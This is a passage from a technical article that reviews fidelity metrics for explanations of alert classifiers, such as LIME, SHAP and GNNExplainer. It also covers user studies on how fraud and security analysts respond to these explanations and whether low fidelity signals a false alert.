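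"Removing" part of a graph can also mean different things. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) points out that published results for one method came from setting the features of the important nodes to zero without deleting their edges. These nodes still pass messages to their neighbours, so much of their influence remains. The same paper compares explanations only when they are equally sparse, because fidelity depends on how much of the graph an explanation includes.

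### Inputs the classifier has never seen

The main objection to all of these measures is that removing features creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. For example, no logging program writes a failed-login line with the words "Failed password" cut out. When the score drops from 0.90 to 0.30, the words may have mattered, or the classifier may behave erratically on a mangled line.

The direction of the error depends on the classifier. If it has learned that nearly everything is harmless, it may give a low score to any strange input, which makes comprehensiveness look better than it should and sufficiency look worse. A classifier that detects unexpected events, like the one on the factory rig, could instead give strange inputs a higher score. Removing the important links from a graph might make the rest even more unexpected, and the score would rise even though the explanation was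 correct.

With tabular data, the tester also has to choose a value to stand for "removed", and the choice matters here as it does for SHAP. Subhash and colleagues say that the right value varies with the task and the domain. Suppose an explanation lists the amount of a suspicious payment as important, and the tester replaces the amount with zero. If the classifier has learned that tiny payments often come before a large fraud, its score stays high and the amount looks irrelevant. Replacing the amount with the customer's average payment might halve the score.

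One fix is to remove fewer edges at a time. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) computes fidelity-plus after deleting each important edge with probability α₁, and fidelity-minus after keeping all the important edges and each of the others with probability α₂. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the ordinary measures. The altered graphs stay closer to real ones, and the paper shows that the new measures remain reliable in a wide range of settings where the ordinary ones may not.

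A small α₁ makes the signal weaker and noisier. With four important edges and α₁ at 0.25, a copy loses one of them on average, and about 32% of copies lose none, so each alert needs many copies. Redundant signs are also a problem, because a small α₁ rarely removes them all at once.

A more drastic repair is to retrain the classifier. In a procedure called ROAR, researchers remove the supposedly important features from the data and train a new classifier on what remains, so that it has been trained on inputs with missing features. DeYoung and colleagues mention ROAR as a close relative of their own measures. Retraining can help a team choose between LIME and SHAP, but it cannot supply a score for an individual alert in a queue, because it tests an explanation method across a dataset and the retrained classifier is not the one that raised the alerts.

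A third approach uses only real cases. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, treat an explanation as a property that other cases may share, and measure how often the classifier gives those cases the same prediction. They call this sufficiency too, but here a higher score is better. Suppose the explanation of the App4 alert is that App4 read a variable that does not hold numbers. If 60 of last month's 1,000 links fit that description and the classifier flagged 45 of them, this sufficiency score is 0.75.

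The inputs are all real, but the result depends on which cases occur. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recognizer whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia. A software update that makes App4 read many more text variables could suddenly change the score of an old explanation. Rare kinds of alerts may also have only two or three similar cases to count.

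### Whether the measures agree

Better inputs would not make the measures agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this using a classifier with only four on-or-off features. They use infidelity as well as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. An explanation gives each feature a weight, and the weights predict how far the classifier's score will fall when certain features change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual fall, so lower is better.

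In their example, all four features are on, and the score is scaled to equal 1 in that state. Switching off feature 1 lowers the score by 0.60, feature 2 by 0.15, feature 3 by 0.10 and feature 4 by 0.05. Three explanations weight the features differently, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the two features that each explanation weights highest.

| Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
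|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation scores best in one column. The explanation that gives the exact effect of each individual feature comes last on sufficiency, because features 1 and 2 alone produce a classifier score of only 0.05. This happens even though switching on another feature never lowers the classifier's score.

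Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no single measure is the correct one in general. A list of features can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. They think the choice of measure should depend on how people will use the explanation. This seems right for alerts. A reviewer who finds an innocent reason for the named features and wants to close the alert needs high comprehensiveness, because otherwise the classifier would have flagged the case even without those features. Sufficiency is more useful to a reviewer who wants to know whether the named features alone justify the alert.

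Fidelity measures may also differ because some of them are bad. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested fidelity metrics on decision trees, whose reasoning can be read directly, so they knew the perfect explanation in each case. They ran two experiments on public datasets of 52,000 images each. Every metric gave these perfect explanations less than a perfect score, and the best was off by 30%. The researchers judged the metrics too unreliable for real use.

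I would not read the 30% as an error rate for alerts, 

since the test used images, and a tree can reach the same answer by another branch after a feature is gone, in which case a small drop is the correct result. It does undermine the idea that a high number certifies an explanation and a low one condemns it. *XAI-Units* (2025) takes a similar view: the metrics give only a rough idea of how one method compares with another, with no absolute scale of quality.

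### Random explanations of vulnerable code

Cheng and colleagues tested fidelity on classifiers that flag code as vulnerable. They applied ten explanation methods to seven classifiers, using synthetic test programs and real open-source code. As a control, they picked parts of the code at random, five times for each sample, and scored these selections as if they were explanations.

On the real code, the random selections scored high on fidelity-minus (in the version where higher is better) and low on fidelity-plus for all four graph-based classifiers. Keeping only a few random nodes preserved the classifier's score about as well as an explanation should. Cheng and colleagues decided that fidelity-minus might not be an adequate measure and then relied mainly on fidelity-plus.

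Part of the reason may be that the masking blanked the features of the other nodes but left every edge in place, so the classifier still received the shape of the program. If shape alone is enough to support the prediction, any selection of nodes will look sufficient. A team that wants to use fidelity-minus on its own alerts should run the random control first, which takes little effort.

The researchers also knew which lines triggered each vulnerability in the synthetic programs, and which lines a fix would change. GNNExplainer's explanations of one of the classifiers on these programs had fidelity between 74% and 92%, but covered only 7% to 64% of the triggering lines and 18% to 66% of the lines to fix. Across methods, high fidelity was not associated with good coverage.

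The fidelity scores may still have been right, because the classifiers had learned irrelevant patterns and often flagged code that the researchers had repaired by hand. A faithful explanation of such a classifier should miss the vulnerable lines. All the explained cases were true positives, so the experiment cannot show whether false positives would have scored lower.

### Fidelity as overlap between a rule and a subgraph

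The score proposed for filtering alerts on the factory rig measures overlap between explanations rather than the effect of removing features. *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* introduced it for a graph neural network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. As on the factory rig, GNNExplainer marks a subgraph for each prediction, and a learning program supplies general rules, such as "contains a methyl group". Two steps then produce the score.

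1. For a molecule that fits a rule, a reasoning program lists the facts that make the rule true of it. If there are several such lists, the method uses the shortest.
2. The method translates those facts back into edges or node features and counts how many of them GNNExplainer marked.

overlap = (elements the rule needs that GNNExplainer also marked) / (elements the rule needs)

A methyl group is a carbon atom bonded to three hydrogen atoms, so the rule needs three edges. If GNNExplainer marked two of them, the overlap is 2/3, or about 0.67.

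The possible values depend on how many elements the rule needs. A rule with three edges can get 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, while a rule that needs one element can get only 0 or 1. The denominator also counts only elements in the rule, so an explainer that marks more of the molecule produces higher fidelity. If GNNExplainer marked the whole molecule, every rule would get 1. If a molecule contains two methyl groups, either one makes the rule true with an equally short list of facts. The overlap is then 0 if the reasoning program uses one group and GNNExplainer marked the other, although both point to the same kind of structure.

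The larger problem is that the formula treats GNNExplainer's subgraph as the truth about the network, an assumption stated in the paper. An overlap of 0.67 could mean that the rule misses part of what the network used, or that GNNExplainer failed to mark an edge the network used. The calculation can't distinguish these cases because it never runs the network on an altered molecule.

This assumption may not hold for alerts. Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025), in *PROVEX*, applied GNNExplainer and two other methods to an intrusion detector that reads a graph of system events. They observed that slight changes in the random starting point could change which edges were selected, especially where the graph had redundant paths. They also note that several distinct subgraphs may explain the same anomaly, such as the creation of a process or the file access that follows it. An alert's overlap could therefore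 change from 0.67 to 0.33 on a second run with the same classifier, alert and rule.

Dhanuka and Rastogi respond with an explainer that learns a distribution over possible subgraphs and averages across them. A simpler safeguard would be to run GNNExplainer several times and report the spread of the overlap. Measuring the fidelity-plus of GNNExplainer's subgraph would also help, since a subgraph is a poor standard for judging a rule if removing it doesn't change the classifier's output.

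The paper's definition of fidelity in words does not match its formula. The words define it as the accuracy of a "student", the program that learns the rules, with respect to its "teacher", the neural network. That would normally mean the share of cases on which the two agree. In the earlier example of 1,000 links, the rule about App4 covers 60 links, including 45 that the classifier flagged. If the classifier flagged 50 in all, the two disagree on 15 links that only the rule covers and 5 that only the classifier flagged, so student accuracy is 980/1,000, or 98%.

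This figure is not very informative when alerts are rare, since a rule that covered nothing would reach 95%. It is also the same for every alert the rule covers, so it cannot rank those alerts. Overlap can rank them because it is measured separately for each case. But overlap can be high even when the student imitates the network poorly. In the molecule experiment, where the two classes were equally common, one group of rules agreed with the network's predictions only 56% of the time on average but still had an average overlap of 0.88.

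### What a low value means

| Measure | What a low value means |
|---|---|
| Local R² | The surrogate misses how the score varies near the alert, or the score hardly varies |
| Comprehensiveness, fidelity-plus | The score survives without the named features, because they are the wrong ones or because others are enough |
| Sufficiency, fidelity-minus (as a drop) | The named features almost reproduce the score, which is good |
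| Fidelity-minus as Cheng and colleagues write it | The named features alone do not reproduce the score |
| Deduction test, share keeping the prediction | Altering the named features usually changes the prediction, which is good |
| Augmentation test, share taking on the prediction | The named features do not carry the prediction into other cases |
| Overlap | GNNExplainer marked few of the elements the rule needs, and either could be at fault |
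| Student accuracy | The rule and the classifier often disagree across many cases |

A threshold chosen for one row has no meaning in another. The failed-login line had an R² of 0.93, a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.05. With a minimum of 0.8, it would pass on R², narrowly fail on comprehensiveness, and fail on sufficiency, where lower is better and 0.05 is nearly perfect. Reversing sufficiency so that higher is better still wouldn't put it on the same scale as the other scores. For overlap, a minimum of 0.8 requires all three edges of a three-edge rule but only four edges of a five-edge rule.

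Even with a single measure, a threshold that suits one dataset can fail on another. When Cheng and colleagues used LIME to explain the same design of classifier and altered the top seven tokens, the score fell by an average of 0.86 on the synthetic programs and 0.22 on the real code. Altering randomly selected tokens lowered it by 0.13 and 0.01. A minimum of 0.5 would suit the synthetic programs but reject the typical explanation on real code, even though LIME beat random selection by a much larger ratio there. Reporting each score alongside the score for random explanations of the same length would make such results easier to compare, but a team would still have to set the threshold using its own classifier's alerts.

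## Plausibility, and what explanations do to reviewers' judgement

Reviewers read an explanation and decide whether it makes sense, without removing features or counting overlapping edges. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. Its example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to produce text that sounds like a good explanation, but nothing in its training makes that text match the classifier's calculation.

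### Four combinations

The insurance example in this table is real, and the other three are invented.

| Explanation | Alert | What the reviewer should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | A failed login scores 0.90. The explanation names "Failed password" and "admin", and without them the score falls to 0.15. | The classifier has a sensible reason. Find out who tried to log in, because a badly configured backup script can produce the same line. |
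| Faithful but implausible | A classifier flags a sick-leave policy because the sickness lasted less than 50 years. | The classifier is reacting to filler values in the data. Judge the policy on other evidence and report the fault to the developers. |
| Plausible but unfaithful | A card payment scores 0.91. The explanation names a new phone and a purchase at 3 a.m., but without them the score is still 0.89. | The phone and the hour may be worth checking, but an innocent reason for them does not clear the alert. |
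| Unfaithful and implausible | A card payment scores 0.85. The explanation names the seconds in the timestamp, and changing them does not affect the score. | Ignore the explanation and review the alert as if it had none. |

*Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) describes the 50-year rule, which came from a classifier at the Dutch insurer Achmea. Missing values in the data could be recorded as a filler such as 9999, and these fillers pushed the limits in the classifier's rules far beyond realistic values. Since hardly any sick leave lasts 50 years, the rule only separates records with a real duration from records with a filler.

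This rule comes from the classifier's own decision trees, so the fault lies in the classifier and its data, though a reviewer might blame the explanation method. The alert could still be true. A recorded duration may only mean that the person has claimed sick pay, and people who never claim can't make a fraudulent claim. It could also mean that investigators filled in the field for the cases they looked into, in which case the field would be useless for finding new fraud. Someone who knows how the insurer collected the data can probably settle this, but the reviewer usually can't.

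The plausible but unfaithful explanation can do more damage, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests it may be the worst case when an explanation has legal consequences. In a review queue, it can lead a reviewer to close a true alert. Suppose the classifier flagged the card payment because the shop had featured in several earlier thefts. The reviewer sees from the account history that the customer bought a phone last week and often shops at night, and closes the alert without looking at the shop.

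Explanations written by language models make this more likely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that they can be fluent and persuasive while hiding a spurious correlation or evidence that does not support the answer.

Reviewers can judge an explanation's plausibility by reading it, but not its fidelity. The explanations of the failed login and of the card payment at 3 a.m. look equally plausible on the screen, and only further queries to the classifier would show that they differ in fidelity. This is the main practical reason to calculate a fidelity score.

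### When agreement with experts counts as quality

Evaluations of explanation methods sometimes treat plausibility as evidence that a method works. Kalakoti and colleagues, who studied network alerts at Tallinn University of Technology, score a property they call reliability. The university's analysts consider five features important, including how often the detection rule fires per day and whether a clustering program marked the alert as an outlier. One reliability score is the share of these five that an explanation also ranks in its top five, so it measures how plausible the explanation is to those analysts.

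To score faithfulness, the researchers replaced random groups of features with a baseline value and correlated the resulting drop in the classifier's output with the total weight the explanation gave to those features. They also measured monotonicity, which is whether the output moves consistently as features are added in order of importance. They evaluated LIME, SHAP and two methods for neural networks, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the alert with its activity on a reference input, and Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the alert. The scores are averages over 2,000 cases.

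| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity | Analysts' features in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 68% |
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 74% | 34% |

The classifier used about 42 features, so five picked at random would include about 12% of the analysts' list. All four methods did much better, and Kalakoti and colleagues conclude that the close match with the analysts' features validates the methods.

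That conclusion holds only if the classifier relies on the same features as the analysts. If the classifier had learned a shortcut, an accurate explanation would include the shortcut and get a low reliability score. A program that always returned the analysts' five features would get a perfect score without querying the classifier.

The faithfulness correlation and the reliability score rank the four methods in the same order. But four methods are too few to show that the two properties are correlated, and monotonicity ranks Integrated Gradients second instead of last. A reviewer also can't judge from averages whether a plausible explanation of a particular alert is likely to be faithful.

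Another of their reliability scores measures the share of an explanation's total weight that falls on the analysts' features. For DeepLIFT, its average is 0.78 and its standard deviation is 25.3, which is impossible for a share between 0 and 1. This is probably because the formula adds positive and negative weights together. If the analysts' features have a total weight of 0.30 and the others −0.29, the score is 0.30 / 0.01 = 30. This score should not be used on single alerts.

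Once a separate test has shown that the explanations are faithful, agreement with experts can still show whether the classifier and the analysts use the same evidence. Aiming for plausibility itself is riskier. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation, not a property of the explanation, and calls its pursuit an ethical issue. People give explanations to teach, assign blame, justify themselves or persuade. A vendor who adjusts explanations until analysts like them, without checking fidelity, may only be making them more persuasive.

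### Five fraud experts and three explanations that disagreed

The Achmea case study shows how readily experienced people accept explanations. The insurer had trained its classifier on about 40,000 sick-leave policies, of which it had labelled 129 as fraudulent. The classifier combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each and was wrong on 27.7% of cases left out of training. Fraud experts received only a score for each policy as a starting point for their investigation.

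Collaris and colleagues built two dashboards to help them. The feature dashboard listed each feature's contribution to the score and plotted how the score would change if only that feature varied. The rule dashboard showed a short set of rules taken from the trees that applied to the case. Because the rules leave out some of the classifier's detail, this dashboard also indicated how faithful they were.

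The contributions, the curves and the rules each showed different features to be important. This does not prove any of them wrong. The contributions add up the changes in the score along the branches that the case followed. The curves show how the score changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed, and most were nearly flat because the classifier relied on several features in combination.

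The disagreement did not bother the five fraud experts who saw the results, or the insurer's data science teams. They trusted the explanations and did not question them "even when provoked". The fraud experts also thought the explanations showed the causes of fraud, when they only reflected correlations the classifier had found. Collaris and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

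The experts preferred the rule dashboard, which they found clear and concise. This dashboard had the faithfulness indicator, so the indicator was evidently not enough to make them sceptical. The case study did not compare the dashboard with a version that lacked the indicator, so the indicator may still have had some effect. The study also had no control group and did not measure whether the experts' decisions improved.

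### Whether SHAP helps people judge alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, measured decisions in two experiments. A total of 159 people had to say whether a random forest's positive predictions were right.

The 102 participants in the first experiment were undergraduates on a machine learning course. They judged ten people whom the classifier had predicted to earn more than $50,000 a year. For each person, they first answered using five features and the classifier score, then saw the SHAP values and could change their answer. Accuracy was 59% before they saw the SHAP values and 61% after. A further test ruled out a difference of 5 percentage points or more, which is stronger evidence of little or no effect than simply failing to find one. In a separate round of tasks, SHAP also made no meaningful difference to the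 effort students reported.

The second experiment had 57 participants, mostly graduate students who knew something about SHAP. The classifier used 13 features to predict pupils' mathematics results, and each participant saw SHAP values for half of the cases. In a preliminary round, 20 students had rated how each feature should affect the prediction, so the researchers could measure how well SHAP agreed with intuition. SHAP had no significant effect on accuracy and showed no sign of helping more when it agreed with intuition.

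SHAP did change what people paid attention to. In one case where it gave a large weight to a pupil's absences, 11 of the 29 participants who saw the SHAP values mentioned absences in their reasons, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. According to written reports from the first experiment, students used the plausibility of an explanation to judge whether an alert was true. They took an explanation that seemed intuitive as evidence that the prediction was right, and mentally adjusted the classifier score when the explanation didn't seem intuitive.

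That can work when a faithful explanation shows that the classifier raised an alert for a bad reason. But SHAP values add no facts about the case for a reviewer who already has the features and the score.

These participants were students with no experience of investigating fraud, and five or thirteen features are few enough to take in without help. Weerts and colleagues had expected explanations to save effort mainly when there are too many features to keep in mind.

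### Experiments with professional fraud analysts

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed real transactions from a large online merchant. The merchant's software approves most payments with a low risk score, declines those with a high score and sends those in between to human reviewers. About 15% of the transactions in the experiment were fraudulent. The analysts could approve each transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

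They reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. Two conditions were controls with useless explanations. One named features at random, and the other named irrelevant details such as the seconds in the timestamp or the last two digits of an internet address. Dollar regret is the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. It weights a missed fraud more heavily than a wrongly declined sale.

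| What the analysts saw | Seconds per decision | Recall | Precision | Dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 79.2 | 48.6% | 30.7% | 9.5% |
| Data and classifier score | 51.3 | 49.3% | 42.0% | 8.9% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 38.4% | 38.4% | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 40.5% | 37.0% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 57.7 | 38.7% | 43.3% | 11.6% |
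| Data, score and random features | 56.3 | 38.7% | 42.0% | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 62.2 | 29.9% | 36.5% | 9.7% |

The classifier score made the analysts much faster. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions, and TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree-based classifiers) and TreeInterpreter each slowed them down by about 15 seconds per transaction. At these speeds, an analyst working eight hours without a break would get through about 430 transactions with TreeSHAP and 560 with the score alone. When the queue is too long to finish, some of the transactions the analyst never reaches will be frauds.

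Recall was about 10 percentage points lower with explanations than with the score alone. At a 15% fraud rate, each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference is around eight cases and could easily be chance. The experiment therefore leaves open whether explanations make analysts miss fraud.

Explanations also made the analysts more confident, raising the share of decisions marked "I'm sure" by more than 10 percentage points compared with the score alone, with no matching gain in performance. With random or irrelevant explanations, confidence was about the same as with the score alone, and the analysts rated the quality of the information much lower. They evidently noticed something was wrong with these explanations, yet their decisions were about as good as with the real ones.

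Amarasinghe and colleagues had revised a 2021 experiment that used the same three analysts and found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations. The earlier experiment used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions, treated every error as equally costly and did not let analysts pass cases on. The newer design is closer to real work. Its main weakness is that TreeSHAP came first among the explanations and the useless ones came last, when the analysts may already have learned to ignore the panel. The researchers also did not measure the fidelity of any explanation, so the random condition is only a rough stand-in for low fidelity.

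In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for explanations that showed how the highlighted features related to past decisions. Ranking alerts by similar past cases would partly meet this request. The analysts also wanted the interface to save them time by directing them to the relevant information.

### What security analysts say they want

Research with security analysts relies more on what they say than on what they decide. For *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported a security operations centre. The interviewees saw an alert about a network scan from a conventional detection rule, and a similar alert from a neural network, shown without an explanation, with a LIME explanation and with a SHAP explanation.

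One participant said the explanations pointed to features they would never have thought to check, and that this would speed up their work. But participants did not think the explanations gave them enough to make a decision. One of the top three features in the SHAP explanation was a protocol value that means "No next header for IPv6". An unfamiliar feature like this could be a real sign of scanning or a quirk of the public dataset the researchers trained the network on, and an analyst who finds it interesting cannot tell which from the explanation alone.

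The participants also wanted to know how well the rule or model had performed in the past, including its precision. Past performance is more relevant than a fidelity score to whether a reviewer should believe an alert.

The interviews by Rastogi and colleagues help explain why analysts would accept less accurate output with a relevant explanation. One interviewee reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases. This reasoning overlooks the other 40%, when a wrong lead could waste an hour or cause an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

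Most of the interviewees worked on the first two levels of an operations centre, nine in triage and eleven in incident response. They wanted short summaries and next steps, and rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores or "prediction uncertainty" fields during live work. One manager said a percentage would mean more with context about how the system had produced it. A fidelity score would add another percentage that needs the same kind of context.

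The study is limited because the researchers recruited partly by asking participants to pass on the invitation, which favours people with good professional networks, and because what analysts say about explanations may differ from what they do with them. The paper also reports a small simulated comparison in which an interface that adapted explanations to the analyst's role cut triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%, but that is an improvement only if the model's confidence is reliable.

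### Experiments that varied fidelity

We found no experiment in which researchers showed working alert reviewers a fidelity score, or set the fidelity of the explanations those reviewers saw to known levels. The closest evidence comes from studies of people recruited online for other tasks.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then to label them again while seeing a classifier's predictions. The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw highlights on the four words that mattered most to the classifier, others saw highlights on four random words, and the rest saw no explanation. The researchers checked fidelity by giving the classifier only the highlighted words. The most accurate classifier repeated its original prediction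 98% of the time when given the words that mattered most and 74% of the time when given the random words.

Of 327 participants, 286 gave valid responses. In the table, "followed errors" is the share of opportunities in which people abandoned a correct label to agree with the classifier.

| Explanation | Trust, 97% classifier | Trust, 76% classifier | Followed errors, 97% classifier | Followed errors, 76% classifier |
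|---|---|---|---|---|
| High fidelity | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Random words | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| None | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Fidelity affected reported trust only for the 76% classifier. But with the most accurate classifier, high-fidelity explanations led people to follow its errors six times as often as they did with no explanation, even though they reported slightly less trust. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction shows the words that caused the error, and those words may also mislead a person.

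The result is fragile, because each condition had only about 32 people and the most accurate classifier made about one error in 15 tweets. The 0.36 therefore represents roughly a dozen people who each changed one label. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that high fidelity protects people from a classifier's mistakes.

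In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether fidelity helps people understand a classifier. They showed 200 participants curves and asked them to predict which of two classes an AI would choose. The class depended on a short peak or valley hidden among similar random bumps, and a coloured band highlighted where to look. Because the researchers had written the rule, they knew the right region and could shift the band to cover exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

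| Overlap with the right region | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Participants were clearly less accurate at 70% overlap than at 100%, but reducing the overlap further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Nobody in the two groups with the least overlap scored above 75%, and many participants scored close to 50% even with perfect explanations.

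Participants who found the explanations helpful were reliably better at predicting the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. Asking reviewers whether an explanation is good is therefore a poor way to find bad ones.

The exact percentages should not become thresholds for alerts. An overlap of 70% between two stretches of a curve has no fixed relation to an R² or a comprehensiveness of 0.70. Baer and colleagues also measured how well people predicted the AI's decisions, not whether those decisions were right. But the pattern suggests that small differences in fidelity often don't affect the reader, and that somewhat inaccurate explanations may be almost useless.

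Two studies come closer to working conditions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts judge cases in an interface that looks the same throughout while the version of Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP, varies. Part of the study runs in a sandbox connected to real fraud-review systems. The versions may differ in fidelity, but the interface does not show a fidelity score. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each sort 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four explanation strategies. It did not compare levels of fidelity.

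### Whether reviewers should see the score

There are good arguments for showing reviewers the fidelity score. Reviewers can't detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it, and a warning could stop someone from closing an alert after checking the wrong features. Ndichu and colleagues warn that opaque suppression or prioritisation of alerts encourages either too much trust in the automation or too little. If fidelity affects the order of the queue, reviewers should at least know that it does.

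Reviewers could easily misread the fidelity score itself, though. If an alert has a classifier score of 0.55 and its explanation has an R² of 0.93, a hurried reviewer may take 0.93 as the chance that the alert is true. The students in the first SHAP experiment relied on the classifier score more than on anything except the features themselves, so reviewers would probably trust a second number between 0 and 1 in the same way. Other reviewers may ignore it, as the interviewed security analysts seem to do with uncertainty fields. A warning would also need to be more noticeable than the insurer's indicator, which did not stop the experts from trusting every explanation.

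Using the score without showing it to reviewers avoids some of these problems. The software could generate several explanations, test each one against the classifier and show only an explanation that passes. It should select by fidelity, not by reviewers' ratings. Selecting by ratings would probably eliminate the 50-year rule, and the insurer's developers would then never hear about the filler values.

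If no explanation passes, the reviewer should still get the alert, with a plain message such as "The listed features do not account for this score" or "No reliable explanation available". If the panel were left empty, the reviewer might think the alert is weak. The message should also show whether an explanation failed the test or the method found none, since finding none is a matter of coverage.

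A message in words seems better for triage than a number, with the exact score available to developers and senior analysts who know how the software calculates it. The evidence for this is indirect so far, but a team could test it by giving its reviewers the same alerts and explanations with a score, with a message or with neither. Detecting a fall in recall from 49% to 39% with 80% probability would take about 380 frauds in each condition. If 15% of transactions are fraudulent, that means about 2,500 transactions per condition, or 42 hours of reviewing at a minute each.

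## Whether low fidelity means that an alert is false

Nobody looks at what actually happened when calculating a fidelity score, so a low score can only be indirect evidence that an alert is false. The argument for treating it as evidence has four premises:

1. True alerts follow regular patterns that the explanation method can express.
2. False alerts arise where the classifier behaves irregularly.
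3. The fidelity score detects this irregularity.
4. The fidelity score adds something that the classifier score does not already show.

If fidelity is unrelated to whether an alert is correct, sorting alerts by fidelity is no better than putting them in random order. If the two are related but the classifier score already reflects this, a team gains nothing by computing explanations to rank alerts.

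### Why true alerts might be easier to explain

Attackers reuse tools and fraudsters repeat what worked before, so a modest number of patterns may cover most true alerts. Results from the intrusion detector in *UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026) are consistent with this. The detector combines 100 anomaly detectors, trained only on harmless traffic, with a random forest that corrects their mistakes. A single decision tree reproduced more than 99% of the forest's predictions on each of two public datasets. The same few features, such as packet lengths, kept appearing in LIME explanations of correctly detected attacks.

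But false alerts can be just as regular. Alzubi and Stahl also tested the forest on 2,383 cases from one dataset that the anomaly detectors had got wrong, and the forest misclassified 26% of them. If the tree matched the forest on 99% of these cases too, it reproduced at least 25 of every 26 errors. Benign triggers also produce many regular false alerts, because each one matches the pattern its detection rule describes.

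### Why false alerts might come from irregular behaviour

Where training data is sparse, a classifier has little evidence to base its predictions on, and its output may change abruptly between similar inputs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that a prediction also deserves less confidence near the boundary between two classes, where a small change to the input can alter the outcome. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019) based a confidence score on this idea in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*. Their method generates random variations of an input and counts how many get the same predicted class. If 930 of 1,000 do, the confidence is 0.93. They found low scores for manipulated inputs and for inputs unlike the training data, where networks are also less accurate.

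Classifiers also make errors where their output is steady. Alzubi and Stahl applied LIME to attacks that their forest had misclassified and still got clear explanations, in which the influential features favoured the wrong class. They show only individual examples, and these are missed attacks rather than false alerts, but the same could happen with false alerts.

The App4 alert suggests a limit on what testing the classifier can show. If an intruder and a harmless software update read the same variable in the same way, they leave the same record. The classifier gives both records the same score, and the explanation and its fidelity are also the same, apart from sampling noise. No test of the classifier can therefore distinguish the two alerts.

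### What a fidelity score detects

If the classifier's output changes erratically near an alert, a linear surrogate fits it poorly and R² falls. A low fidelity score can therefore indicate that the output is irregular there.

However, R² and stability can rank alerts in opposite orders. The log line with several redundant signs of an attack had a very stable prediction but an R² of 0. Another alert could have a classifier score of 0.52 and lose exactly 0.03 for each feature removed. A linear surrogate would fit these scores perfectly, giving an R² of 1, but removing any one feature would take the score below 0.5 and change the prediction. The method of Jha and colleagues would mark this alert as doubtful and the log line as safe, while a queue sorted by R² would treat the log line as the more doubtful of the two.

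A low score can also be caused by the explanation method. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measured LIME's fidelity at different distances from three cases in a simple dataset shaped like two crescents. Fidelity was significantly worse close to the case than over a wider area, because features of the classifier far from the case had influenced the surrogate. Fidelity also varied between parts of the same dataset.

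In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) fit a surrogate to one case and measure how far its outputs are from the classifier's on neighbouring cases in the real data. A large gap there is better evidence of local irregularity than a poor fit to artificial copies of the case, although a rare alert may have no close neighbours.

### Three counterexamples

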